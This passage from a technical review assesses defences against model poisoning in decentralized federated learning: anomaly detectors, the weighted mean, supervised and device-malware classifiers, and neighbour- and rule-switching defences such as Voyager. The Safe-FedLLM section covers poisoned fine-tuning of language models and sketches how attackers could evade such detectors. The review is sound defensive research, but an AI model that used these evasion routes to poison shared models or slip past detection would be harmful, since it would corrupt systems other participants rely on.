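The node then trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the heat maps. Unusual heat maps should be harder to reconstruct. The node rejects a neighbour's model if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for all neighbours.

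Zheng and colleagues tested ViCAM-DFL on a node with 24 neighbours, three of them malicious, and presented the results at the European Wireless conference in October 2025. The data were non-IID images from CIFAR-100. ViCAM-DFL flagged every malicious neighbour and no honest ones, with two kinds of neural network. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several models, caught only 8 to 10 per cent of the malicious neighbours. Picking three neighbours at random would have caught 12.5 per cent on average, so the attack had made malicious models look more normal than honest ones by Krum's measure.

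The defence may do worse with more than three attackers, despite its perfect scores with three, because attackers themselves raise the average and standard deviation of the errors. If a share $p$ of the neighbours is malicious, and all malicious neighbours have the same high error and all honest ones the same low error, the malicious ones are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the average. With three attackers among 24 neighbours this is 2.65, well above the limit of 1.5. With eight it is 1.41, so the node would accept all eight, however strange their heat maps were. The autoencoder also trains on the heat maps of all neighbours, so more attackers would give it more malicious ones to learn from.

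Zheng and colleagues also assume that a server compares the heat maps and that the honest participants use the same dataset as the server. Most DFL networks have neither a server nor a shared dataset. A node that tested its neighbours' models on its own images might find that honest models produced unusual heat maps for classes missing from their training data.

### When plain averaging resists poisoning better

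A node may be better off averaging every model it receives if its detector often mistakes unusual data for poisoning. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) proves that this can be true for one type of attack, in which malicious nodes have wrong labels but train and average as the protocol requires.

The result depends on two measures of how many nodes are malicious. The global rate $\delta$ is the share of malicious nodes in the whole network. The local rate $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest share of malicious models among those that any honest node averages, including its own. In a ring of ten nodes with one attacker, the global rate is 1/10 but the local rate is 1/3.

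Peng and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared length of the gradient at the average of the honest models, which is zero when training has fully succeeded. If the data differ enough between nodes, this error grows in proportion to

$$\delta^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ for the weighted mean} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_{\max}^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ for the best robust rules of a certain kind}$$

Here $\xi$ measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ from their average. The rules in question are those, such as the trimmed mean, that always return the honest value when a majority of the models agree exactly. ClippedGossip lacks this property, so the comparison does not cover it. For the ring of ten, the second expression is about 11 times the first. The ratio of the actual errors may be different, because the proofs leave out constants.

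The weighted mean has the advantage because a malicious node that follows the protocol has no more influence than any other node. The malicious node can affect its neighbours strongly at first, but honest models from the rest of the network gradually dilute its effect. A robust rule uses only the neighbours' models and must be applied immediately, so its error depends on the worst-placed honest node.

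The advantage requires several conditions:

- **The attackers only change labels.** Wrong labels can distort the gradient by a limited amount, but an attacker who edits the parameters faces no such limit, as the random noise in Jia and colleagues' experiments showed.
- **The weights are balanced.** As in Gabrielli and Tolomei's formula, the weights that each node assigns and those that it receives must both sum to 1. Equal weights in a star do not meet this condition.
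- **The data differ greatly between nodes.** The effect of the wrong labels must be similar in size to the natural differences between honest nodes.
- **The network puts robust rules at a disadvantage.** Either the local rate is higher than the global one, or the honest nodes are not connected without the malicious ones, or they are only sparsely connected and the local rate is high.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten nodes, one of them malicious, on MNIST and CIFAR-100. In the most uneven split of MNIST, each node had images of only one digit. One test placed the nodes in a line, with the malicious node between honest ones. A rule that rejects the malicious node's model also cuts the line in two, so neither half can learn the other's digits. The weighted mean lets information pass through the malicious node, and it was the most accurate rule in this test. It was also the most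 accurate when the nine honest nodes formed a line and were all connected to a malicious hub.

With IID data, all the rules did well in the line network, and some robust rules beat the weighted mean in the network with the malicious hub. With moderately uneven data in a well-connected network, the two most accurate rules repeatedly discard the model furthest from the average. The weighted mean was therefore better only when the data were very uneven. To choose it, a node would also need to know that its attackers were limited to changing labels, which it cannot learn from the models alone.

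## Supervised classifiers for malicious models and device behaviour

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. If the labels give the type of attack, the classifier can identify which attack is under way, which helps a node choose a response. An anomaly detector only flags unusual behaviour. If a neighbour is only changing the labels in its training data, the node might keep averaging that neighbour's models, which Peng and colleagues found can be the better choice when data are very uneven. It would reject models from a neighbour that sent random noise. But someone has to supply the labelled examples of attacks, and the classifier may not recognise an attack that they don't include.

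### From simulated attacks to a decision

Few nodes have labelled records of real attacks, so researchers usually stage attacks to create them. For DFL they can use Fedstellar, which simulates federated learning with or without a server. Näscher (2023) added poisoning attacks and aggregation rules to Fedstellar in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Poisoning Attack Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*. Despite its title, the thesis mostly concerns simulating attacks and comparing aggregation rules. A later thesis from the same group, *A Framework to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Markaj, 2025), addresses detection.

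Whoever stages an attack knows which nodes are malicious, so they can label the data without extra work. Attackers who train shadow models for membership inference get their labels the same way. The next step is to turn each model or device recording into a list of numbers, called features. Training then adjusts the classifier so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

One of the simplest classifiers is logistic regression, which calculates the probability that an example is malicious as

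$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a^\top x + c)}}$$

where $x$ is the list of features, and training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $c$. Suppose a model has the features 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.6. The weighted sum is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. A node with a threshold of 0.5 would reject this model, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would accept it.

A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest nodes. A detector that checks a device every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about 29 false alarms a day.

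### Classifying received models

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, built a classifier of this kind for the joint fine-tuning of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested it only with a server. The clients used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix it adapts. The features are the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer during local training:

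$$x = \text{concat}(B_t - B_0)$$

$B_0$ holds the values at the start of the round and $B_t$ those after $t$ training steps. Before joint training began, the researchers trained a logistic regression on updates labelled honest or malicious. The honest updates came from training on ordinary chatbot conversations, and the malicious ones from training on harmful material.

Tao and colleagues compared three ways of turning the classifier's output into a client's weight in the average. The client-level method scores only the final update of each round and averages the results over rounds. The step-level method classifies the update after every training step and keeps a running count of honest and malicious verdicts, in which older verdicts gradually fade:

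$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + b, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + m, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $b$ and $m$ are the numbers of honest and malicious verdicts in the round, and $\gamma$ is below 1. If both counts start at 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the classifier flags eight of ten steps, the client's weight is 2.9/11.8, or about 0.25. In the shadow-level method, each client also trains a second set of LoRA matrices, which is used only for detection and is never included in the average.

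The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when 30 per cent of the clients trained on BeaverTails, a dataset that includes harmful answers. Safety is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an AI judge rated safe. Quality is a score out of 10 on ordinary requests. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are the two sets of conversations that honest clients used.

| | LMSYS-Chat: safety / quality | WildChat: safety / quality |
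|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 75.8 / 2.72 | 53.9 / 4.17 |
| Attack, plain average | 14.8 / 3.18 | 7.9 / 3.95 |
| Attack, Multi-Krum | 20.6 / 2.96 | 4.4 / 4.30 |
| Attack, step-level | 76.4 / 3.07 | 52.5 / 3.02 |
| Attack, client-level | 66.0 / 3.05 | 54.8 / 3.95 |
| Attack, shadow-level | 77.1 / 3.20 | 51.4 / 4.10 |

The classifier restored most or all of the lost safety. On LMSYS-Chat, Multi-Krum did best of the seven older defences by this measure. On WildChat, all seven did slightly worse than no defence. The step-level method lowered quality on WildChat by more than a point.

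These attackers trained normally on bad data and did not try to disguise their updates. The honest and malicious examples also came from separate datasets, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. An attacker who mixed harmful answers into ordinary conversations would be a harder test.

The classifier's accuracy also declines as training goes on. The learning rate falls and the shared model changes, so later updates look less like those in the classifier's training data. In the step-level and client-level methods, Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's weight after a set number of rounds. An attacker who behaves honestly until then would keep a high weight for the rest of training. The shadow-level method does not need to fix the weights, because its second set of matrices does not depend on the shared model. But the client trains that set itself, so an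 attacker could train it on harmless text and poison only the update that goes into the shared model.

#### Moving the method to DFL

A DFL node could not easily calculate these features, because it does not normally have its neighbour's $B_0$. It could subtract the model the neighbour sent in the previous round, but the difference would include the effect of the neighbour's averaging as well as its training. A DFL classifier would have to learn from these mixed differences, which would vary with the topology.

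Other features may transfer more easily. *FedLNS* (2026) uses only changes in a language model's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network and contain few parameters. When a method compares all of a model's millions or billions of parameters, ordinary variation between honest clients can hide an attack. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes each update with 22 structural features and six that track how its spectrum drifts. Both methods run on a server and separate honest from malicious updates without training on labelled attacks, but a supervised classifier could use the same features.

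Checking a model's behaviour on test inputs can also reveal attacks that are not apparent from its parameters. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) reports tests in which attackers targeted one of 16 radio channels. Early in training, honest models differed so much that the detector missed the malicious ones. Later, the detector identified the malicious models by their lower accuracy on the targeted channel. When attackers targeted two channels, the detector removed every malicious update once training had converged. A central fusion centre ran these checks.

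*Decentralized Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning* extends the same idea by having edge servers test each client's accuracy on individual classes as well as its overall accuracy. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) instead has randomly chosen clients test updates on their own data, and no client tests its own update. This design assumes IID data, so it may fail where nodes lack some classes.

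### Classifying device behaviour

Malware can turn an honest participant's device into an attacker, and it may leave signs on the device before the device sends any poisoned model. Device classifiers look for these signs in system calls (programs' requests to the operating system), processor and memory use, file activity and network traffic.

Feng, Huertas Celdran and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in DFL in *A Crowdsensing Intrusion Detection Dataset For Decentralized Federated Learning Models*. They recorded eight Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) working as sensors for ElectroSense, a volunteer network that monitors radio signals. Each device ran for four hours in its normal state and four hours under each of eight malware programs, for a total of 288 hours across all devices. The malware programs were a botnet program, three backdoors (here, programs that give an intruder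 remote access), two rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, one ransomware program and one cryptocurrency miner.

The team summarised the recordings in 30-second windows with 687 features. One feature was designed to catch ransomware, whose encrypted files look like random data. It uses the entropy of the first 100 bytes of each changed file:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of bytes with value $i$. Entropy is 0 if all the bytes are the same and 6.64 if all 100 are different. The feature counts files that score 6 or more. Three statistical tests then picked the 32 features most closely related to the labels, and this entropy count was not among them. Most of the 32 were system calls.

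The classifier was a neural network with 32 inputs, 128 hidden units and nine outputs, one for normal behaviour and one for each malware program. The nodes trained it together for ten rounds with plain averaging, in a simulated network. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for evenly split data. A model trained on all the data in one place scored 93.7.

| | 4 nodes | 8 nodes | 16 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
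| With a server | 73.3 | 62.7 | not tested |
| DFL, fully connected | 86.7 | 80.6 | 67.9 |
| DFL, ring | 87.5 | 79.0 | not tested |
| DFL, star | 88.4 | 80.6 | not tested |

Performance fell as the number of nodes rose, since each node then had less data. Topology made little difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that their data suit DFL better than server-based learning. But in a fully connected network with plain averaging and equal amounts of data, every node calculates the same average that a server would, so the gap of 13 to 18 points suggests that the runs differed in some other way.

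The scores may also be too high. A 288-hour period contains 34,560 non-overlapping 30-second windows, but the dataset has 342,106 records. If the windows overlap, near-identical records could appear in both the training and the test data. The team also ran the malware in endless loops to make its effects as visible as possible, and the effects of real malware may be much less visible.

#### Pairing a classifier with an anomaly detector

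Four of the same researchers had earlier built a two-part detector from recordings with the same design (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Creation of New Datasets for Decentralized Federated Learning*). The first part is an autoencoder trained to compress 22 features of normal behaviour to two numbers and then reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error indicates abnormal behaviour. A separate classifier then uses 30 features to identify the malware.

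To choose features, they sorted each feature's values into ten bins and used cosine distance to compare the histogram for normal behaviour with the histogram for each malware program. The distance is 0 if the two histograms have the same shape and 1 if no bin contains values from both. For the autoencoder, they kept features whose distance from normal was more than 0.1 for every malware program.

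The autoencoder's F1 score was about 69 per cent in DFL, compared with 74 per cent with pooled data. Its precision was high, so it must have missed many attacks. With a precision of 95 per cent, for example, an F1 of 69 per cent would mean that it detected only 54 per cent of them. The classifier scored about 70 per cent with pooled data, with a server and in DFL, with only a few points between the three results. It was best at recognising the botnet and the rootkits. These results do not show the large advantage of DFL over server-based learning reported in the later paper.

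#### Infected devices and dishonest owners

These classifiers detect malware but may miss poisoned training. A node that flips its labels performs the same calculations as an honest one, so its system calls and processor use may look normal. Neither team ran poisoned training on the devices it recorded.

*Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, by Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, came closer to this problem. Their eight attacks altered the radio measurements themselves, for example by adding noise, copying one part of the spectrum over another or repeating old data. Three made the device request more random numbers because they had to generate noise. Altering data can therefore leave traces if it makes the device do extra work. The team recorded 75 kinds of event on four Raspberry Pis in 50-second windows, and compared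 an autoencoder with a supervised neural network that separated normal from attacked behaviour. A central coordinator ran the training.

Device monitoring also depends on accurate readings from the device. In Han and colleagues' system, a control program checks the monitors every ten seconds and restarts any that have stopped. This helps against crashes and crude sabotage, but a rootkit with control of the operating system could falsify the readings. An owner who wants to poison the network can ignore the alarm. Device classifiers therefore protect participants whose devices someone else has infected, but neighbours still need to check the models that a dishonest owner sends.

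### Attacks missing from the training data

A classifier with nine outputs has to choose one of them, so it will label a new kind of malware either as normal or as whichever known program it most resembles. Misidentifying the malware could be worse than leaving it unnamed if the node then chooses the wrong response.

One remedy is to pair the classifier with an autoencoder. If the autoencoder raises an alarm but the classifier labels the behaviour normal, the node can treat it as an unknown attack. This works only if the autoencoder detects the attack, and Han and colleagues' recall results suggest that it often would not. They also used all eight malware programs to choose the autoencoder's features, so even though it trained only on normal behaviour, its score does not show how well it would detect malware that was not used to choose them.

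*Decentralized Federated Learning for IoT Malware Detection at the Multi-Access Edge* (2025) reports much better detection without attack labels. Its autoencoder caught about 99 per cent of botnet traffic, even on a type of device left out of training. A group of edge servers, rather than a single server, combined the models, and a rotating committee approved the result. However, botnets often send floods of traffic, which are easier to notice than a program that quietly changes training labels.

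Nodes that have not seen an attack can also learn to detect it by training with nodes that have, though this does not help if no participant has recorded the attack. *Decentralized Federated Learning for Network Security* tested detectors of malware in encrypted web traffic, using normal traffic from ten users and traffic from six malware programs. Clients detected a wider range of threats, and detected them more accurately, with federated training than with their own data alone. Although the approach is described as decentralised in the title, it is unclear from the abstract whether a server combined the models.

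### Different devices and uneven data

Supervised learning may handle non-IID data better than anomaly detection, because researchers can simulate honest nodes with unusual data and train the classifier not to classify them as malicious. To do this, they must anticipate how data will differ across real nodes.

Hardware affects device classifiers, as does the mix of classes. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues found that their three Raspberry Pi 4s behaved alike, but that the Raspberry Pi 3 had a different normal range for most events. The same attack also affected different features on different types of device. A classifier trained on one type could therefore misclassify another type's normal behaviour as an attack, or miss the attack. Training a separate classifier for each type would reduce this problem, but each would have fewer labelled examples.

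Feng and colleagues tested uneven data by giving eight fully connected nodes different mixes of classes, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (alpha = 1). F1 fell from 80.6 to 79.3 per cent, while accuracy rose from 83.2 to 84.0 per cent. Both changes are smaller than the spread of about 4 points in the evenly split test, so the experiment shows no clear effect. They also did not test whether a classifier works on a device type missing from its training data.

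### Poisoned labels

When nodes train the detector together, an attacker can poison it. The attacker could label its own malware as normal so that every node learns to ignore it, much as the attacker did in Demir and colleagues' vehicle network.

Robust aggregation can limit the damage. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues defended their detectors with the median and two versions of the trimmed mean, and made up to a third of the participants malicious. Their coordinator could compare every participant's model, but a DFL node sees only its neighbours' models.

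Another option is to train the classifier on examples from a trusted source before joint training starts, and then leave it unchanged. Tao and colleagues did this, so their malicious clients could not corrupt it. However, a fixed classifier cannot learn about new attacks or adapt as honest models change. Updating it requires new labels, and the nodes must then decide whose labels to trust.

### Who trains and distributes the classifier

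A server can train a detector and apply it to every client. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a reference model on public data to provide examples for a second model, which audits the clients' updates. This method needs no labelled attacks. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) objects that a trusted third party has to create both models, which is unrealistic in a system designed to deal with untrustworthy participants.

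Carney and colleagues let the participants choose a detector by vote. Each client trains a "judge" on public data, as follows:

1. The client simulates honest training and calculates nine statistics of the gradients in each batch, such as their mean, range and skewness.
2. It summarises each statistic over all batches with five numbers, which gives 45 features.
3. It trains an isolation forest on these features. This type of anomaly detector splits the data at random and flags examples that a few splits are enough to separate from the rest.

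The clients publish their classifiers on a blockchain and test each one on clean public data, which it must label normal to pass. They encrypt their votes, add them up without revealing individual ones, and select the classifier with the most votes. In each round, every client runs this classifier on every model, and the clients include a model in the average only if more than half of them accept it.

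Carney and colleagues report high accuracy against flipped labels, the only attack they consider. But the vote has a serious weakness, because a malicious client could submit a judge that classifies everything as normal and receive a perfect score on clean data. The clients could prevent this by also testing the judges on simulated attacks and rejecting any that missed them. This would require labelled attacks, which the isolation forest was meant to make unnecessary.

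Every client also checks every model, so the number of checks grows with the square of the number of clients. With 20 clients, there are 400 checks per round. The clients all agree on a single shared model, whereas in DFL each node averages for itself. In a sparse network, nodes could vote once on a judge and then apply it only to their neighbours' models, but a node with two neighbours would have no large group of voters to correct its mistakes.

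If every node has a copy of the classifier, the attacker has one too. Logistic regression is especially easy to evade because its score depends on a single weighted sum. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can lower the score by shifting the features in one direction, and can check the result before sending the model. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* assumes an attacker that knows how the detector works but not the server's thresholds or its record of past updates. DFL nodes could keep an attacker uncertain about some of the same things if each set its own threshold and kept its history of neighbours' models private.

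## Moving target defence by changing neighbours and aggregation rules

Private thresholds leave an attacker uncertain about one part of a node's defence. Moving target defence (MTD), which dates from 2009, extends this uncertainty by changing the system's configuration over time. To resist poisoning, a DFL node can change its neighbours, its aggregation rule or both.

### What to move, how and when

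Zeng (2024), in *Improving the Model Robustness of DFL in Non-IID Environment*, describes a moving target defence system by three elements, $\langle C, M, T \rangle$. $C$ is the set of configurations the system can switch between, $M$ is the strategy for choosing the next one, and $T$ is the timing of the switches.

Ye (2024), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized Federated Learning through Moving Target Defense*, lists parts of a DFL system that could be changed, including network addresses, encryption keys, connections, aggregation rules and the machines on which nodes run. Switching addresses hinders eavesdroppers, and changing files or software libraries on a device hinders malware, but neither stops a neighbour from sending a poisoned model, which changing connections or aggregation rules can do. The set of options should be large, because an attacker guessing among three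 rules will be right a third of the time.

Zeng distinguishes three kinds of moving target defence. Shuffling rearranges existing parts of the system, such as the connections between nodes. Diversity switches between components that do the same job differently, and redundancy keeps spare copies of components. With any of them, the changes need some randomness, or the attacker can learn the pattern and plan for it.

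A node can change its configuration proactively or reactively. A proactive node makes changes on a schedule, whether or not it has noticed an attack. This can disrupt undetected attacks, but every change adds overhead and may drop honest neighbours unnecessarily. A reactive node waits for an alarm. This avoids needless changes, but the node does not respond to an attack that raises no alarm. Some systems combine the two approaches.

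### Voyager

Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, designed a reactive defence that gives a node more neighbours when one of its current ones looks malicious. It has three parts:

1. **The anomaly detector** compares each received model with the node's own, layer by layer, using cosine similarity. A low similarity triggers the next step. (The published algorithm raises the alarm when similarity is high, but the thresholds make sense only the other way round.)
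2. **The topology explorer** looks through the neighbours of the node's neighbours, then through their neighbours, and so on. It adds nodes with a high enough reputation to a list until the list is long enough.
3. **The connection deployer** links the node to everyone on the list. The nodes exchange models and reputation scores, and each node merges the models with Krum.

Voyager does not disconnect the suspicious neighbour. It relies on the new neighbours to outnumber the attackers, so that Krum chooses an honest model.

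The team set the thresholds by hand after measuring how similar honest and poisoned models were on IID data:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest models | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Honest model and one with flipped labels | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Honest model and one with added noise | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the threshold is only 0.01 above the similarity of a model with flipped labels. Non-IID data would cause a worse problem. In the later measurement on non-IID MNIST data, an honest and a poisoned model had a similarity of 0.54, so that attack would not trigger Voyager with a threshold of 0.5.

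#### How likely is a node to meet an attacker?

Voyager's design rests on a calculation of how many malicious neighbours a node should expect. Suppose a network has $N$ nodes, $M$ of them malicious, and an honest node's $d$ neighbours are a random selection of the other $N-1$. There are $\binom{N-1}{d}$ possible selections. To end up with exactly $k$ malicious neighbours, the node must draw $k$ from the $M$ malicious nodes and the remaining $d-k$ from the other honest ones. The probability is therefore

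$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-1-M}{d-k}}{\binom{N-1}{d}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing cards without putting them back. (The paper writes $d$ as twice the "average degree", which is correct only if that means the number of links divided by the number of nodes.)

A node with nine others in its network, three of them malicious, can choose three neighbours in 84 ways. All three are honest in 20 of these, so a node choosing at random gets at least one malicious neighbour with probability 64/84. Two neighbours are malicious in 18 of the choices and all three are in one, so malicious neighbours outnumber honest ones with probability 19/84.

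There are also 84 ways to choose six neighbours, and only one of them avoids every attacker, so the node meets at least one attacker with probability 83/84. But the three attackers can never outnumber the honest nodes among six neighbours. At worst there are three of each, and the node's own model breaks the tie.

| Neighbours | At least one is malicious | More are malicious than honest | Too many attackers for Krum's guarantee |
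|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 8% | 58% |
| 3 | 76% | 23% | 76% |
| 6 | 99% | 0% | 24% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is stricter because Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers requires at least $2f+3$ models, including the node's own. A node with six neighbours has seven models, so the guarantee covers at most two attackers.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a node reduces its risk by adding trusted neighbours. Their formula divides the average number of malicious neighbours in the network by the node's own number of neighbours, which implies that every extra neighbour is honest. If an honest node chooses its neighbours at random, the expected malicious share is $M/(N-1)$ regardless of how many it chooses, where $M$ of the network's $N$ nodes are malicious. Extra neighbours only make an unlucky selection less likely, which helps only while most nodes are honest. If six of the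 nine other nodes were malicious, malicious neighbours would outnumber honest ones 77 per cent of the time with three neighbours and always with seven. When most nodes are malicious, Voyager therefore depends on its reputation check to find the honest ones.

Voyager uses the same calculation to set the target length of the list at twice the expected number of malicious neighbours, plus two. In a ring of ten nodes with three attackers, this is $2 \times (2 \times 3/9) + 2 = 3.3$, so a node stops at four neighbours. The node needs the malicious share of the network to calculate this, but a real node would not know it. The formula also uses an average, but a node whose two original neighbours are both malicious would need more than two honest additions before Krum's guarantee applied.

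#### Voyager's results

The Voyager tests used ten nodes with IID data, in ring, star and random networks. Malicious nodes gave their training examples random labels or added heavy noise to their models. Without an attack, Voyager did as well as the aggregation rules it was compared with, which included plain averaging, Krum and the trimmed mean. Krum and the trimmed mean stopped working once more than half of the nodes were malicious. Voyager had the highest F1 score on all three datasets, even when 60 per cent of the nodes were malicious.

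Voyager calculates reputation scores by comparing models, but only for nodes already on the list, so the first score for any other node has to come from somewhere else. If it comes from other nodes, a malicious neighbour could give its accomplices high scores. The tests did not cover this attack, because the attackers only sent bad models and did not lie about reputations or about who their neighbours were.

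### Changing only the aggregation rule

Ye tested the other option, in which a node keeps its neighbours but changes how it merges their models. In proactive mode, each honest node switches at random between Krum, the median and the trimmed mean each round. In reactive mode, a node that detects malicious neighbours switches to a new rule, excludes those neighbours and sends a list of them to other nodes, which do the same. In the published code, the recipients do not check the list, so an attacker could list honest nodes and make the rest of the network ignore them.

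Ye used ten fully connected nodes with IID data and made one, five or eight of them add noise to their models. With one malicious node, proactive switching helped on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but F1 still dropped sharply on MNIST. The MNIST drop is hard to explain, since all three aggregation rules should withstand one noisy model in ten. Reactive switching was less reliable, and neither mode gave much protection when half or more of the nodes were malicious.

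This weakness is expected, because all three rules need an honest majority. Switching between them should help most against an attacker who has prepared for one rule. For example, LIE was especially damaging on CIFAR-10 when every node used Krum, but nodes choosing at random among three rules would use Krum in only a third of the rounds. Ye's attackers sent the same kind of noise whatever the rule, so unpredictability gave the defenders no advantage.

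### The framework for non-IID data

In their 2024 work on non-IID data, Feng and colleagues, including Ye and Zeng, combined both kinds of change and replaced the fixed thresholds. Before averaging, a node gives each received model two scores and changes its neighbours or aggregation rule if necessary. Zeng's thesis contains much of the code.

#### Scores and thresholds

The first score is similarity to the node's own model. The paper describes it as cosine similarity, but its algorithm uses Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of parameters. Zeng chose distance after a trial with ten nodes in which it separated honest from malicious models more clearly. The code converts the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

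$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\left(1 - \frac{\lVert a_l - b_l\rVert}{\lVert a_l\rVert + \lVert b_l\rVert}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of layers in the neural network, and $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the parameters of layer $l$ in the two models. Identical models score 1. The second score, which Sentinel also uses, is the received model's loss on the node's own examples.

The node uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together, to decide which scores are suspicious. With Zeng's settings, this amounts to sorting the scores and starting a new group wherever two successive scores are more than 0.1 apart. More than one group raises the alarm, and the threshold is then halfway between the lowest score in the top group and the highest score in the bottom group. For example, similarities of 0.42, 0.45, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.78 form two groups, and the threshold is (0.71 + 0.45)/2 = 0.58.

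Feng and colleagues present this as a way to avoid setting thresholds in advance, but the gap of 0.1 is a fixed setting too, and it may not suit non-IID data. Their measurements on MNIST can be converted to Zeng's score if the models are treated as single layers of equal length. With IID data, two honest models would score 0.65, and an honest and a poisoned model would score 0.50, far enough apart to raise the alarm. With non-IID data, the scores would be 0.55 and 0.52, so DBSCAN would put them in one group and the node would have to rely on the loss.

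Loss can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a node's own model has a loss of 0.40 on its examples, and two honest neighbours' models have losses of 0.45 and 0.70, the second higher because that neighbour has different data. The gap of 0.25 between the neighbours raises the alarm, and the threshold of 0.575 makes the node drop the second neighbour even though nobody is attacking.

#### Changing neighbours and rules

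After an alarm, the node disconnects from neighbours whose similarity is too low or whose loss is too high, and connects to other nodes that pass both tests. In Zeng's code, however, the node does not drop a neighbour for high loss if that neighbour's model still does better than the node's own.

If all the scores fall into one group, a reactive node does nothing, while a proactive node still makes changes, using its own loss as the limit. If this leaves the proactive node with too few neighbours, it adds the nodes with the most similar models until it has enough.

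As in Ye's design, the aggregation rule is chosen at random, either in every round or after an alarm. The paper lists plain averaging among the rules, but the algorithm and the code leave it out.

### Results with up to 70 per cent of nodes malicious

The main tests used ten nodes, ten rounds of training and three datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), each split among the nodes using a Dirichlet distribution with an alpha of 0.5. The networks began as rings, stars or fully connected graphs, and 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the nodes were malicious. Zeng ran 1,020 experiments in all, including ones without attacks.

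Changing neighbours protected the honest nodes well against random labels. With 70 per cent of the nodes malicious in a fully connected network, F1 fell below 20 per cent on every dataset under plain averaging, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. When nodes changed neighbours, F1 stayed above 90 per cent on MNIST and was about 80 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 70 per cent on CIFAR-10. The results were similar when attackers added noise. A single malicious node adding noise reduced F1 on MNIST to about 2 per cent under plain averaging. Reactive and proactive changes worked about equally well.

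Again, changing only the aggregation rule brought little benefit. It helped against noise when few nodes were malicious, mainly because it replaced plain averaging with a more robust rule, but it failed once half the nodes were malicious.

Outer nodes in a star network can benefit from changing neighbours because they otherwise receive models only from the hub. On MNIST with random labels and no defence, F1 in a star network was 92, 63, 90 and 58 per cent as the malicious share rose from 10 to 70 per cent. Zeng found that the hub was malicious in the 30 and 70 per cent tests. When nodes could change neighbours, the starting topology hardly mattered after about three rounds. In one test that began with a fully connected network, the honest nodes ended up linked only to one another.

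In a harder test with an alpha of 0.1, F1 fell for every defence, but the versions that changed neighbours remained the best against random labels and noise.

#### Backdoors

Neither kind of change reliably stopped backdoors. The table gives Zeng's attack success rates on MNIST, in per cent.

| Malicious nodes | No defence | Changing neighbours | Changing neighbours and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 14 | 6 |
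| 30% | 95 | 80 | 9 |
| 50% | 100 | 98 | 75 |
| 70% | 100 | 76 | 42 |

Most of the failure comes from how nodes score their neighbours. A node measures loss on examples without the trigger, where a backdoored model does well, and planting a backdoor may change the parameters only slightly. Feng and colleagues compared the scores that honest nodes gave their neighbours and found that noisy models scored clearly differently from honest ones, while the scores of backdoored and honest models overlapped.

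Changing the aggregation rule appears to have helped a great deal, especially with 30 per cent of the nodes malicious. But the nodes that changed only their neighbours used plain averaging, so the improvement may come from using robust rules rather than from switching between them. A test that combined changing neighbours with a fixed median would show whether switching rules adds anything. Both defences also did better with 70 per cent of the nodes malicious than with 50 per cent, which suggests that chance, or which nodes were malicious, had a large effect on these figures.

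### Resisting a malicious majority

The median and Krum favour the larger group of models. The 2024 framework instead favours the group that is most similar to the node's own model and performs best on the node's data. Suppose a node has two honest neighbours, with similarities of 0.62 and 0.65, and seven malicious ones, with similarities between 0.05 and 0.12. The threshold is (0.62 + 0.12)/2 = 0.37, so the node keeps the two honest neighbours and drops the rest. It would do the same with 70 attackers in that range. The number of attackers would matter only if some could make their models more similar to the node's own than the honest models are.

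That is an advantage over counting votes, but the experiments do not show how much a node gains from the neighbours it keeps because, as with Sentinel, they include no comparison with honest nodes that train alone. Under the noise attack, F1 on MNIST stayed near 95 per cent as the malicious share rose from 10 to 70 per cent, although the number of honest nodes fell from nine to three. If these scores depended much on cooperation, they should have fallen as honest partners disappeared.

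### The puzzle of the CIFAR-10 results

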